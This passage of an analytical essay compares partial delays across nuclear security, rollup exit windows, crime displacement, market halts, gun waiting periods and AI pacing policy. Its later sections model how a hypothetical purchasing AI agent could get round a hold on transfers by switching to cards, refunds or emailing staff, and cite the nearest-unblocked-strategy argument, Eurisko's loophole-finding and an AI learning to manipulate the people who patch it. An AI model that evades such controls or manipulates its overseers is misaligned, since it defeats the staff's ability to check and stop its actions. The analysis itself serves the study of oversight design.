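An analyst has to give the most weight to the weakest paths because the intruder chooses which path to take. It makes sense to examine more than one because the figures are rough, and the path ranked second may be the worst. The analyst also needs the next few figures to know how much a repair will achieve. If the weakest path scores 50% and the next 55%, fixing the first raises the site's score by only five points.

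Balance alone doesn't make a site safe. If every path has a 20% chance of interruption, the site is balanced, but the guards will usually arrive too late. Coverage requires a high enough chance of interruption on even the weakest path. An unbalanced site can meet this requirement, but it has probably spent more than necessary on its stronger paths.

All of these scores depend on the list of paths. Bennett wrote in 1977 that EASI's usefulness depended on the user's ability to identify the significant sequences of actions. The sequence diagram covers all "realistic" paths, and someone has to decide which paths are realistic. The International Training Course acknowledges that expert opinion enters every approach it teaches, from modelling the site to interpreting the results. As a further check, it has operators, guards and analysts use a model or map of the site to work through possible attacks.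 This can reveal things the diagram left out, but it can't show that the diagram is complete.

Defenders can also reduce the number of routes an analyst has to consider. The National Nuclear Security Administration lists forcing intruders onto predictable routes as one purpose of delay. Vehicle barriers, for example, make people approach on foot.

### Exit windows

Blockchain auditors check a different kind of list. A blockchain is a shared ledger kept by many computers, and a *smart contract* is a program that runs on one. Transactions are slow and expensive on Ethereum, the best-known blockchain for such programs, so companies have built *rollups*, which process transactions elsewhere and post the results to Ethereum. Users put money into a contract on Ethereum, trade on the rollup, and withdraw the money when they want to leave.

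Developers often let someone replace a smart contract's code so that they can fix bugs and add features. But whoever can replace the code can also write a version that freezes or takes the users' money. Some projects therefore impose a delay between announcing an upgrade and putting it into effect, so that users can withdraw their money before the new code takes control of it.

L2BEAT, an organisation that assesses rollups and similar systems, measures whether users have time to leave before an upgrade takes effect. L2BEAT's *The Risk Rosette Framework* defines the *exit window* as the upgrade delay minus the delays users face in leaving. If an upgrade takes effect after 10 days and a withdrawal takes 3, users have 7 days to notice the announcement and decide. If both take 7 days, users have no time to decide. Until December 2023, L2BEAT rated projects on how easily they could be upgraded,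 without subtracting the time needed to leave.

L2BEAT gives its best grade to windows of at least 30 days and a middle grade to those of at least 7 days. It counts a window as zero if users can't get out when the operators fail or refuse to cooperate.

Many systems have more than one way to make an upgrade. Let $D_i$ be the delay on the $i$-th way and $E$ the time users need to leave. The exit window is then

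$$W=\max\left(0,\ \min_i D_i-E\right).$$

A project might delay upgrades by 30 days when its members vote for them and by 10 days when its developers propose them. If one account can also upgrade the contract instantly, $\min_i D_i$ is zero and so is the exit window. An emergency council that may skip the delay is another such route. Giving users a separate emergency exit does not help either. IPTF, a group that publishes design patterns for institutions using Ethereum, notes that an operator who can instantly upgrade the contract containing the exit can also remove the exit.

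### How many projects allow instant upgrades

According to IPTF's guidance, 86% of 129 projects allow instant upgrades without an exit window. The figure comes from *Ethical Risk Analysis of L2 Rollups* (Ishmaev, Anceaume and colleagues, 2025), which analysed L2BEAT's data as of July 2025. L2BEAT had marked 111 of the 129 as giving users no time to leave before an unwanted regular upgrade, because their contracts could be upgraded instantly.

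The sample included the two main types of rollup and L2BEAT's "Other" category, which contains some of the least secure systems. The figure is a share of projects, so a tiny project counts as much as one holding billions of dollars, and it doesn't measure the share of users' money at risk.

Ishmaev and colleagues also collected 32 public incidents from June 2022 to August 2025. In 19 of them, the component that orders transactions halted, failed or slowed down. Few of the 32 involved harmful upgrades, so the authors describe the missing exit windows as a latent hazard, but they give fixing them high priority because the losses could be large.

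Operators have used the power to upgrade instantly, though. *Towards a Formal Foundation for Blockchain ZK Rollups* (Chaliasos, Firsov and Livshits, 2024) describes a case on Blast, a rollup that held over $3 billion. After someone exploited an application running on it, Blast's operators quickly upgraded a contract to block the attacker's addresses. They meant well, but they could have blocked anyone else's addresses just as quickly. Ishmaev and colleagues seem to have classified this incident as censorship, so counting incidents by type may understate how often instant upgrades play a part.

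There doesn't appear to be a newer count as broad as theirs. In October 2026, L2BEAT's *Risk Analysis* listed 22 rollups. The first was Base, which the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase developed. L2BEAT's *Base Chain* still listed Base's exit window as "None". Two groups have to approve each upgrade, but it can take effect as soon as both have signed. The first group approved one update on June 22, 2026, and the second approved it on June 23. It took effect 43 minutes later. Base publishes its upgrades before the groups sign them, but the code doesn't require it to.

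L2BEAT nevertheless places Base at Stage 1 on its maturity scale of 0 to 2. Since July 2025, the Stage 1 requirement in L2BEAT's *The Stages Framework* has been worded to cover every route. Apart from bugs, the "only way" to block withdrawals indefinitely or push through invalid ones must be to compromise at least 75% of a security council. Upgrades by anyone else must give users a window of at least 7 days. A Stage 1 project may therefore protect some routes with a delay and others by requiring many people to agree. Stage 2 requires a window of at least 30 days, except for bugs that the system itself detects.

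### When everyone leaves at once

The exit window is calculated from how long one user needs to leave, but a worrying upgrade may prompt thousands to leave at once. Suppose an upgrade takes effect after 10 days, and 12,000 users ask to withdraw on the first day. If the system can process 1,000 requests a day, the last users would get out on day 12, two days after the new code took effect. An attacker could cause the same problem by filling the queue with worthless requests.

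Chaliasos and colleagues modelled a queue on Ethereum through which users can force a rollup to process their transactions. They used Alloy, a language for describing a system's rules precisely enough that software can search for cases in which they fail. The search showed that the rollup could halt if upgrades waited only for a fixed time. If a user queues a transaction and an upgrade then takes effect that forbids it, the rollup can neither skip the transaction nor process it.

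In their solution, the operator announces the upgrade, and users have a set period in which to submit requests. The queue then closes to new requests, and the upgrade can take effect only after the system has processed every request already in it. The operator therefore can't speed up the upgrade by ignoring the queue. The period still has to be long enough for users to notice the announcement and submit their requests.

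Alloy checks only systems up to a chosen size, such as five or seven objects of each kind. Finding no failure is good evidence that the rules work, but it does not prove that they work in larger systems.

### Listing what an administrator can do

An auditor can't calculate an exit window without knowing every way to make an upgrade. IPTF recommends first listing every function an administrator can call and every storage slot (a place where the contract keeps a value). The developer labels each one *operational*, such as a fee, or *structural*, such as the withdrawal rules. Structural code goes into a contract that nobody can upgrade. Operational settings can still be changed, but only after a delay at least as long as users need to withdraw.

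The auditor then checks that no administrator can affect anything structural, even indirectly. A function that looks harmless may change a value that another part of the system relies on. For example, a button that pauses new deposits can also trap users' money if the withdrawal code checks whether the system is paused. IPTF warns that a single missed function breaks the whole guarantee.

Auditors have to do this by reading the code that is running, since the documentation may be wrong or out of date. They also have to repeat it whenever the code changes. When Base upgraded its contracts in early October 2026, L2BEAT recorded 61 changes. At least two gave an existing account or contract a new power, including the power to delay a scheduled upgrade.

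Users may not read the list even if it is published. In his talk *the REAL state of L2s*, L2BEAT's founder Kiepuszewski (2024) admitted that the information about who could upgrade each system was buried so deep in L2BEAT's pages that probably only researchers and enthusiasts looked at it. The code may also show that an upgrade requires five separate keys, but it can't show whether five different people hold them. Kiepuszewski gives the example of Multichain, a project that claimed to be very decentralised and turned out not to be. Outsiders had no way to check the claim.

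### Which kind of list an AI agent allows

A contract can do only what its code permits, so an auditor who has read all of the code can in principle list every power an administrator has. Bugs remain a problem, so L2BEAT's Stage 1 rule excludes them. There is no similar record of everything a person can do to a building, so an analyst can list the doors from the plans but has to think of other ways in, such as breaking through a shared wall.

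The purchasing agent resembles the contract only in part. Its company can ask the bank and the card issuer what the agent's accounts allow, and the answer will include transfers, cards and refunds. But if the agent can also send email, it could ask someone in accounts to pay an invoice, and the payment would go out under that person's name. Even a complete list of the agent's own payment permissions would not include this route.

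In this respect the agent is more like an insider at a guarded site. The International Training Course describes insiders as having some mix of knowledge, access and authority that typically lets them bypass part of the protection. The course provides software for analysing outsiders' paths, but analysts work through insider cases by hand, on worksheets.

The agent's tools therefore largely determine how complete the list can be. If the purchasing agent can only call a dozen fixed functions, none of which contacts a person or runs new code, the company can audit it much as IPTF would audit a contract. If the agent has a web browser and an email account, the company can still list the permissions it has granted, but someone will have to judge what the agent could do with them.

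## What happens when only some routes are delayed

A company that can't list everything its purchasing agent could do will probably delay only some of the routes. The network model can't predict how often an agent held up on one route will take another. The only way to find out is to look at people and organisations that have been in that position.

### Waiting, switching and giving up

Suppose that when actors meet a delay of length $d$ on one route, a share $s$ of them switch to an undelayed route at no cost, and the rest wait. The average delay added is then

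$$(1-s)\,d.$$

The strict claim that partial coverage gains nothing is the case $s=1$.

The average delay can mislead, though. Suppose 100 companies each put a 24-hour hold on transfers, and 80 of their 100 purchasing agents switch to cards. The average added delay is 4.8 hours, but 80 payments leave at once and the other 20 wait a full day. If staff need six hours to respond, they can stop those 20. Extending the hold to a year would raise the average to 73 days, and staff could still stop only 20. Once the hold is as long as the response time, the number of payments staff can stop depends on how many actors wait.

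A longer hold may also persuade more of them to switch. The figures below are invented, but the pattern is plausible.

| Hold on transfers | Agents that switch | Average delay added | Payments staff can stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 10% | 54 minutes | None |
| 6 hours | 50% | 3 hours | 50% |
| 24 hours | 90% | 2 hours 24 minutes | 10% |

Here the 24-hour hold does worse than the 6-hour hold on both measures. A company that adds a generous margin to its hold in case staff are slow could lose more from switching than it gains from the extra time.

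The formula leaves out actors who give up instead of waiting or switching. Giving up is the best result for the defender. The formula also assumes that switching takes no time, but a purchasing agent loses 1 hour 55 minutes when it moves from cards to refunds.

Criminologists call a measured shift from a restricted action to an unrestricted one *displacement*. If a restricted crime falls by 100 cases and similar crimes rise by 40 as a result, displacement is 40%, which is a rough estimate of $s$. Much of the evidence concerns barriers and bans, but it also applies to delays, because an actor with a quick alternative has no reason to care whether the first route is slow or closed. It is less useful for estimating how many people give up, because people facing a delay can wait instead.

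### Hijackings, car thefts and other crimes

American airports began screening all passengers with metal detectors in January 1973. Enders and Sandler (1993), in *The Effectiveness of Antiterrorism Policies*, examined quarterly counts of transnational terrorist incidents from 1968 to 1988. They used vector autoregression, which lets several series of counts influence one another over time, to test whether a fall in one kind of attack came with a rise in another. Hijackings fell after the detectors arrived, while other kinds of hostage-taking and assassinations rose. Similarly, when the United States fortified its embassies, seizures of buildings fell but assassinations increased.

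This is evidence of switching, but only in aggregate. Quarterly totals can't show whether the people who carried out the later kidnappings would otherwise have hijacked aircraft. At about the same time, in February 1973, the United States and Cuba agreed to return or prosecute hijackers, which gave some would-be hijackers a separate reason to stop. The totals also count each incident once, however many people it harmed, so they don't show whether the world became safer overall.

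*Are Counter-Terrorism Strategies Effective?* (Lum, Kennedy and Sherley, 2006) found more than 20,000 studies of terrorism, but only seven evaluated a counter-terrorism measure with even moderate rigour. The pooled results on metal detectors again showed fewer hijackings and more attacks of other kinds. However, several of the seven studies came from Enders, Sandler and their collaborators, who used much the same data, so the pooled estimate adds less confirmation than the number of studies suggests.

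Restricting one action can also reduce others. Criminologists call this *diffusion of benefits*, and it can happen if offenders don't know exactly where a new restriction ends. *A Situational Model of Displacement and Diffusion Following the Introduction of Airport Metal Detectors* (Hsu and Apel, 2015) re-examined the metal detectors, allowing for both displacement and diffusion.

For ordinary crime, Guerette and Bowers (2009) looked for both effects in 102 evaluations of projects that made particular crimes harder to commit. In *Assessing the Extent of Crime Displacement and Diffusion of Benefits*, they report 574 observations, because one evaluation might check several neighbouring areas or several kinds of crime. Displacement appeared in 26% of the observations and diffusion in 27%. Thirteen of the evaluations had enough data to compare the crime that moved to other places with the crime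 the project prevented. Where crime did move, the increase elsewhere tended to be smaller than the project's gains.

If every offender switched, displacement would appear nearly everywhere and cancel the gains, so these results are hard to reconcile with the strict claim. The 26% is how often researchers saw any displacement, small or large, so it is not an estimate of $s$. Evaluators also usually check only the surrounding streets, so they miss a burglar who moves across town or takes up fraud. The true amount of switching is therefore probably higher than the evaluations show, though it would have to be much higher for the strict claim to hold.

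Steering locks come closer to a direct test of coverage. They delay theft rather than prevent it, since a thief with enough time can break one. West Germany required them on all cars, old and new, in the early 1960s, and car theft fell. Britain required them only on new cars, from 1971. *Crime as Opportunity* (Mayhew, Clarke and colleagues, 1976) found that thieves in London then took fewer new cars and more old ones. The two countries differed in other ways, so this is not a controlled comparison, but the result is what the network model would predict. A thief who just wants to drive home can easily take an older car, but the British rule probably held back thieves who wanted to sell that year's model, because an older car was no substitute.

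### Halting one market while another stays open

Traders in financial markets can switch routes in less than a second. On October 19, 1987, American share prices fell by more than a fifth, and President Reagan appointed a task force under Nicholas Brady to find out why. Investors could sell shares in New York or get much the same protection in Chicago by selling index futures, contracts whose value follows a share index. The Brady report, published in January 1988, concluded that the markets for shares, index futures and options were in effect one market. It recommended that the exchanges coordinate *circuit breakers*, such as price limits and temporary trading halts, across all three.

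A trading halt is an imposed delay that gives people time to find out what is happening, arrange credit and decide whether they still want to sell. If it covers only shares, investors who are determined to sell can sell futures instead, and falling futures prices will put more pressure on shares when the halt ends.

American exchanges now coordinate their largest halts. If the S&P 500 index falls 7% before 3:25 p.m., trading in all listed shares stops for 15 minutes. This happened four times in March 2020. Some smaller halts still leave other routes open. When buy and sell orders for one share are badly out of balance, the exchange that lists it can stop trading it without requiring other exchanges to stop. *When a Halt Is Not a Halt* (Chakrabarty, Corwin and Panayides, 2011) studies the trading that continued elsewhere during such halts on the New York Stock Exchange.

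Professional traders come close to the case $s=1$. They know where else they can trade, they already have accounts there, and their software can redirect an order immediately. Some will still wait, because an exchange with fewer buyers may be able to absorb a small order but not a large one. Someone selling a million shares might lose more from the worse price than from a few minutes' delay.

Traders can also act before the halt begins. In *Circuit Breakers and Market Volatility*, Subrahmanyam (1994) used a theoretical model to show that traders who expect a halt may sell early to avoid being caught by it. Those sales can push prices towards the level that triggers the halt. A route can therefore be a substitute simply because it is available before the delay starts. If a company announces on Friday that it will hold all transfers from Monday, a purchasing agent that wants to avoid the hold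 can pay over the weekend.

### Waiting to buy a gun

Some American states make people wait a few days between buying a handgun and collecting it. Someone who wants to hurt another person can often find another weapon, borrow a gun, or use one already in the house. If everyone affected did so, waiting periods would not change the number of deaths.

In *Handgun Waiting Periods Reduce Gun Deaths*, Luca, Malhotra and Poliquin (2017) compared states that changed their waiting-period laws with states that didn't, using every change since 1970. They estimated that waiting periods reduce gun homicides by about 17%. A state that adopts a waiting period may be changing in other ways at the same time, so they also studied the Brady Act, a federal law that imposed a temporary wait in 1994 on states that had none. This helps because those states hadn't chosen the timing. The federal results also pointed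 to fewer gun homicides.

Two other studies found no significant effect on homicide. *Looking Down the Barrel of a Loaded Gun* (Edwards, Nesson and colleagues, 2018), which also compared states as their laws changed, found that purchase delays reduced gun suicides by 2 to 5%, with no statistically significant rise in suicides by other means. *Homicide and Suicide Rates Associated With Implementation of the Brady Handgun Violence Prevention Act* (Ludwig and Cook, 2000) compared the 32 states that the Act directly affected with the other 18. It found that gun suicides fell among people aged 55 and over, especially in states where the Act had added a waiting period as well as background checks.

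The evidence is therefore stronger for suicide than for homicide, as one would expect if many of the people affected are in a short crisis. The wait can help them even if other methods remain available, because it only has to outlast the impulse, and someone who survives the crisis often doesn't look for another way.

The studies compare death rates across whole states and can't follow the individual buyers who had to wait. An effect of 2 to 5% is also small enough that a modest rise in other suicides could go undetected. People with no gun at home are only some of those at risk, so even a perfect delay on purchases would have a limited effect on the total.

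Unlike the company's hold on transfers, a waiting period can work with nobody watching, because the buyer may change their mind. The success of waiting periods is good evidence that the strict claim doesn't hold as a general rule about people, but a company shouldn't expect the same result from a program that will still have the same instructions tomorrow.

### Six weeks without pretraining

Dario Amodei, who runs Claude's developer, Anthropic, argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that AI developers need to slow down enough to avoid serious mistakes. According to Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*, he also disclosed in the essay that Anthropic had put off pretraining its next frontier model by at least six weeks, from November to January. *Pretraining* is the first stage of building a language model, in which it learns to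 predict text from an enormous collection. Anthropic wanted the time to improve the model's alignment (how reliably it behaves as its developers intend) and to protect its weights, the numbers a thief would need to copy it. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay.

The next day, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published its response, *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026). Lifland reports that the group's model puts the resulting delay to dangerous capabilities at a median of only 2 to 3 days, because Anthropic delayed a pretraining run without stopping its research and development. Lifland thinks the model slightly understates the delay.

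Two or three days is 5 to 7% of six weeks, which corresponds to an $s$ of about 0.93 to 0.95 in the formula from the start of this section. Here $s$ is the share of the delay that other work makes up for, rather than the share of people who switch, but the arithmetic is the same.

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested that developers agree on limits based partly on *perplexity*, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. They would not train models that score better than the limit until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. Pachocki acknowledged that this wouldn't account for advances outside pretraining. In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) say that gap could be large. After pretraining, *post-training* improves a model's reasoning and its ability to carry out tasks. Larsen and colleagues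 find it plausible that post-training alone could turn an existing pretrained model into an AI as capable as the best human AI researchers. That AI could then most likely build still more capable ones without breaking the perplexity limit.

Post-training would then be a complete substitute route. It is also unclear how much Anthropic gave up by pausing. In the comments on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), a forum post that quotes the announcement, one person asked whether the company might have just finished pretraining some models and planned to spend the time on post-training anyway. The commenter offered no evidence for this. Another pointed out that Anthropic was making other sacrifices, such as moving more than 100 technical employees from frontier development to safety work, which Rojas also reports. Moving those employees could slow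 the other routes as well.

Researchers can also make up time after a delay ends by using more efficient methods they found while the training run was on hold. *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) calls this an "algorithmic overhang" and gives it as one reason to delay the use of new models rather than their training. If researchers use a 42-day delay to shorten a run from 90 days to 75, the run finishes only 27 days late.

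Larsen and colleagues argue that a delay that creates an overhang does net harm only if the faster progress afterwards outweighs the time gained. They support the perplexity proposal despite the routes it leaves open, partly because developers could add further limits later.

The small figure for Anthropic's delay also depends on which outcome it measures. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial", because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. The start of Anthropic's next training run is delayed by the full six weeks, and more post-training can't bring it forward. If the purpose was to have better security in place before that run began, the company gained all the time it wanted, but it gained very little if the purpose was to postpone the arrival of dangerous AI.

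The second outcome also has routes through other companies. Scientific American reports in *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren't convinced* that Anthropic has said a pause would hold only if the leading laboratories took part and could credibly show that they had slowed down. The Brady report made much the same argument about stock exchanges.

### Delays that apply again and again

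Companies increasingly use their newest models to help build the next ones. Amodei also proposed that they wait 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more capable model in this way. Anthropic has committed to a 14-day version as an experiment.

This wait also leaves a substitute route open, since researchers can keep working with the previous model. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) gives this as the reason the effect on artificial superintelligence (ASI) is limited. It compares the 126 days with the extra year or two that Amodei had earlier hoped to gain from slowing down. Still, 126 days is more than twice the length of the wait, which is impossible under the formula $(1-s)d$.

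The formula assumes that an actor meets the delay once. A company that uses each model to help build the next would meet this one at every generation. If there are $n$ generations before the outcome, and the older model makes up for a share $s$ of each wait, the total is roughly

$$n(1-s)\,d.$$

If each of six generations has a 10-day wait and an older model makes up for half of it, the outcome arrives 30 days late. The real process is messier, because a slower start also leaves later generations with less help. But because the delay repeats, a short one with an obvious substitute can gain more time than a long one that applies once.

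Another approach is to restrict something that all the routes need. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) propose limiting the share of a company's computing power that goes into making its models more capable. Pretraining, post-training and experiments with new methods all use computing power, so a company can't avoid the limit by switching between them, which makes the limit close to a cut in the network model. Larsen and Dean roughly estimate that a 15% cap starting in January 2027 would cause a one-year delay in the "intelligence explosion", a period of very rapid progress driven by AI systems doing AI research.

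| Restriction | Modelled delay | What it delays |
|---|---|---|
| One pretraining run postponed by 6 weeks | 2 to 3 days (Lifland) | Dangerous capabilities |
| 14-day wait before each new model helps with AI research | About 2 weeks (Lifland) | Full automation of AI research |
| The same 14-day wait | 37 days (Gould and Bostock) | Superintelligence |
| 60- to 90-day wait | About 2 months (Lifland) | Full automation of AI research |
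| 60-day wait | 126 days (Gould and Bostock) | Superintelligence |
| 15% cap on computing power for capabilities research | About a year (Larsen and Dean) | The intelligence explosion |

These are all forecasts, and none has been tested against what happened. They also aren't independent, because Gould and Bostock used the AI Futures Project's model and the other figures come from the AI Futures Project itself. They forecast different outcomes, and Lifland generously assumes that the 60- to 90-day wait would apply to every incremental improvement. The ranking of the restrictions is more believable than the exact numbers, because it follows from which routes each restriction leaves open.

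In *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, elifland and romeo (2026) consider the two policies about equally good, with a slight preference for the cap, which closes more routes. They would use both if politics allowed it, because the cap slows progress immediately and the lag has more lasting benefits.

### Which actors a partial delay holds back

Evidence on waiting periods suggests that a partial delay works well on people who act on impulse. Its effect depends on whether the impulse passes before the person finds another way. A three-day wait for a gun may be long enough for someone in a crisis, but useless against someone who has planned a killing for months.

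Suppose the purchasing agent has to pay a $10,000 invoice, the card company charges 3%, and each hour's delay costs the company $20. Paying by card costs an extra $300, the same as 15 hours of delay. An agent that keeps costs down will wait through a 6-hour hold, which costs $120, but will switch to the card to avoid a 24-hour hold, which costs $480. The company can therefore reduce switching by making the other routes more expensive, even if it can't delay them. This doesn't work if the agent doesn't mind the cost, as with a thief spending the company's money.

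Some actors don't switch to a faster route because they don't know they can, but this protection tends to wear off. An agent that has always paid by transfer may never have looked at its other permissions, and a hold gives it a reason to look. If it finds a faster route, it can use that route every time afterwards. An evaluation that covers only the first month of a new hold may therefore overstate its long-term effect. Whether AI agents remain ignorant of their alternatives depends heavily on how capable they are.

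The effect of a partial delay also depends on how committed people are to the outcome. A passer-by who steals from an unlocked car may walk on if the doors are locked, while a professional thief will try the next street. People can also be fully committed to an outcome but flexible about the method. A group that wants publicity or the release of prisoners, for example, does not need to hijack an aircraft to get it. Such a group is the hardest to hold back with a partial delay.

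These differences make it risky to estimate $s$ from everyone who meets the delay. Suppose a company puts a hold on 1,000 transfers, 990 honest and 10 thefts. The honest payers all wait because they are in no hurry, and the thieves all switch to cards. Only 1% of payments switch, so the hold will seem to work almost perfectly. But all 10 thieves have avoided the delay, and the 990 payments it held were ones that staff had no reason to stop.

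## How greater capability opens more routes

A hold on transfers may work for months because the purchasing agent has never looked for another way to pay. If the company then switches the agent to a more capable language model, the hold may stop working, even though the agent's permissions haven't changed.

Greater capability makes more routes feasible. An agent can use a route only if it can carry out every step, and the route threatens coverage only if the agent can finish it within the response time. Suppose a company puts holds on transfers and card payments but not on supplier refunds, because refunds already take two hours, most of it spent exchanging messages with the supplier. If a better model can settle a refund in 5 minutes, money can leave as quickly as it could before the holds. Greater capability doesn't speed up every route, since a cheque still takes three days to clear.

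A more capable agent is also more likely to find routes that were already feasible. The old model could have emailed someone in accounts and asked them to pay an invoice, but it may never have identified that option.

Greater capability also makes switching routes faster. An agent may know about refunds but spend three hours on rejected forms before getting one right, so it does better to wait out a two-hour hold. An agent that fills in the forms correctly the first time has no such reason to wait.

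### The chance of finding a route

Call a route uncovered if the agent could finish it within the response time and no delay makes it slower than that. Suppose there are $k$ uncovered routes, and the agent finds each one with probability $p$, independently of the others. It misses all of them with probability $(1-p)^k$, so the chance that it finds at least one is

$$1-(1-p)^k.$$

| Uncovered routes | $p=0.05$ | $p=0.2$ |
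|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 20% |
| 2 | 10% | 36% |
| 10 | 40% | 89% |
| 20 | 64% | 99% |
| 40 | 87% | Over 99.9% |

Having more feasible routes increases $k$, the number left uncovered, and a better search increases $p$, the chance of finding each one. With 20 uncovered routes, raising $p$ from 0.05 to 0.2 increases the chance of finding at least one from 64% to 99%.

Partial coverage also protects much less against a more capable agent. Covering 10 of the 20 routes lowers the weaker agent's chance from 64% to 40%, but lowers the stronger agent's only from 99% to 89%. A company that will accept a 10% risk can leave two routes uncovered against the weaker agent, but must cover all 20 against the stronger one.

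Long routes probably gain the most from an increase in capability. If an agent gets each step right 80% of the time, it completes a three-step route 51% of the time and a nine-step route 13% of the time. At 95% per step, it completes them 86% and 63% of the time, so success becomes less than twice as likely on the short route but almost five times as likely on the long one. A company that left long routes uncovered because its agent kept failing to complete them can't assume the next model will fail too.

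Routes often aren't independent, because they depend on the same idea. If all 20 involve asking a colleague for help, and the agent has a 20% chance of thinking of that, its chance of finding at least one route is 20%, compared with 99% if the routes were independent. Differences between routes raise the chance for a given average $p$. If every agent notices one route and no agent ever notices the other 19, the average $p$ is 0.05, but the chance of finding at least one is 100%, compared with 64% for 20 independent routes that each have a $p$ of 0.05.

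Agents differ as well. If half of them never look for alternatives and the other half find each route with probability 0.1, the average is again 0.05, but only 44% of agents find a route. A company may also run many copies of its agent. Five copies that search independently and share what they find would raise the weaker agent's chance of finding a route from 64% to 99%, although copies of one model tend to find the same routes, so the real increase would be smaller. The exact percentages are therefore of little use unless we know how the routes are related. The direction of the effect is more reliable, because adding a route or making one easier to find never lowers the chance that the agent finds at least one.

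### The nearest unblocked strategy

The discovery model treats all routes alike and does not predict which one an agent will take. Arbital's *Nearest unblocked strategy*, a page on an AI alignment reference site, argues that an agent's next choice will often closely resemble the route just blocked.

The page's example is an AI whose goal is to produce human happiness. At first it tells jokes and takes out the rubbish. As it becomes more capable, it plans to give people heroin, so its programmers add a large penalty for that. It turns to cocaine, and when they penalise all the known drugs, it thinks about how to invent a new one. Later it plans to build a separate machine to administer heroin, then to pay people to administer it, and then to run advertisements persuading people to take it voluntarily. After each patch the AI may behave well for a while, but the trouble returns when it becomes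 capable enough to consider something new. A period of good behaviour is therefore weak evidence that the latest patch has solved the problem.

In symbols, the AI at round $i$ picks the option $X_i$ that scores highest on some measure $U_i$. The programmers add a penalty $P_i$, which is large and negative for the options it describes and zero for everything else:

$$U_{i+1}=U_i+P_i.$$

Options that the penalty doesn't cover keep their scores, so whatever made $X_i$ attractive still counts in favour of any similar option among them.

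Some simple algebra shows how little a narrow penalty may cost the AI. Suppose that options have distances between them, according to how different they are, and that the score changes by at most $L$ for each unit of distance. If the penalty covers everything closer to $X$ than $r$, then any option $X'$ at exactly that distance satisfies

$$U(X')\ge U(X)-Lr.$$

The best remaining option scores at least as well as $X'$, but it need not be nearby, because something quite different could score higher still. For the purchasing agent, the next best option after a transfer might be a refund, which looks nothing like a transfer. Options that resemble a transfer are a good place for the company to start looking for missing routes, but it also has to cover routes that don't.

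Arbital lists three conditions for the problem to recur. The AI must be searching for whatever achieves some result, so that it moves to another option when one is blocked. The domain must be too complicated for the programmers to describe all the nearby options. And the programmers must be unable to specify exactly what they value. Noughts and crosses fails the second condition, since anyone can check that no other square works like the centre. Chess fails the third. Nobody can list all the good moves, but programmers can specify exactly which final positions are wins, so they don't have to keep patching the program's criteria for a good move.

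A purchasing agent with a dozen fixed functions is closer to noughts and crosses, while one with a browser and an email account easily meets the second condition. The third condition is only partly met, because the company can say exactly whether money has left its account but not which payments it would have wanted.

In the early 1980s, Douglas Lenat's computer program Eurisko designed fleets for a naval wargame whose rules made each side keep some ships out of battle as fuel tenders. Eurisko used warships as tenders and had them trade places with damaged ships from the front line. The tournament's directors then changed the rules to make these swaps slower, which amounted to an imposed delay. According to Lenat, the new rules created more loopholes than they removed. In one, a damaged ship sank itself so that it wouldn't slow the rest of the fleet.

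Arbital concludes that an AI should choose from a set of approved strategies, rather than from any strategy that isn't banned. For the company, that would mean permitting a few named ways to pay and refusing all others.

In the comments on the page, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano agreed with most of the argument but doubted it would matter much in practice. He thought a design like "maximise this, except for these bad ways of doing it" was so obviously hopeless that reasonable people wouldn't build it. He took the argument as a reason to avoid AIs that pursue an explicit, directly defined goal. The page's author suspected that the alternatives Christiano had in mind would also search over rich domains.

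Today's language-model agents fall somewhere between these positions. Nobody has given the purchasing agent a formula to maximize, but it has a task and looks for ways to complete it. When a transfer doesn't go through, the invoice is still unpaid, so the agent has as much reason to try a card as it had to try the transfer.

### Learning what a restriction is for

An AI could instead treat each patch as an example to learn from. Suppose a cleaning robot breaks a white vase, and its owner forbids it to break white vases. It then breaks a blue one and a red one, and gets a new rule each time. A robot that looks for what these rules have in common should work out that it mustn't break any vases. The more ambitious hope is that a good enough collection of patches would let an AI infer restrictions nobody had thought to mention, such as one against imprisoning children.

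There is some reason to expect this to work, since learning systems often settle on simple rules that fit their examples, and "don't break vases" is simpler than "don't break white vases". But sometimes the unwanted rule is the simpler one. If people reward an AI by pressing a button, then "get the button pressed" fits its experience and is simpler than any account of what the people wanted. An AI that learns from patches could similarly learn the rule "stop people from writing more patches", and start manipulating the people who write them.

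An agent could make the same mistake about a hold on transfers. It could infer that staff want time to check money before it leaves, which would apply equally to cards and refunds. Or it could infer that transfers are slower than cards. The second explanation is simpler, and it is true of many ordinary systems.

A more capable agent should be better at telling these explanations apart, just as it is better at finding routes. Suppose an agent understands what a hold is for, and respects that purpose on every route, with probability $g$. If this doesn't depend on which routes it finds, the chance that it gets round the hold is

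$$(1-g)\left(1-(1-p)^k\right).$$

With 20 uncovered routes, a weak agent with $p=0.05$ and $g=0.2$ gets round the hold 51% of the time. A stronger agent with $p=0.2$ and the same $g$ gets round it 79% of the time, but if its $g$ has also risen to 0.8, the figure is only 20%. Greater capability could therefore make a partial delay work better or worse.

Once the search is nearly certain to succeed, improving it further makes almost no difference, and the result depends on $g$ alone. Understanding is only part of $g$, since an agent can know why staff want six hours and still pay by card because it gives more weight to finishing the task. More capability may well improve the agent's understanding, but its effect on the agent's respect for the delay depends on how developers train the agent, so the optimistic reply is harder to rely on than the argument about search.

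### What agents do when a tool fails

Most evidence on how readily agents change routes comes from benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks) in which researchers deliberately break some of an agent's tools. These tests measure how well agents recover from faults, not how they behave under a restriction. Nobody has told the agent not to pursue the outcome, so the user would usually want it to switch to another tool.

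*Agent Planning Benchmark* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested how 12 models chose their next action in 300 cases where an important tool had returned an error and a working substitute was available. Gemini 3 Pro and the largest Qwen3VL model chose the substitute in about 78% of cases, while Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4o did so in less than 45%. Gemini 2.5 Flash often retried the broken tool, and GPT-4o often used a different tool to do something else. No model declined to act in more than 2% of cases.

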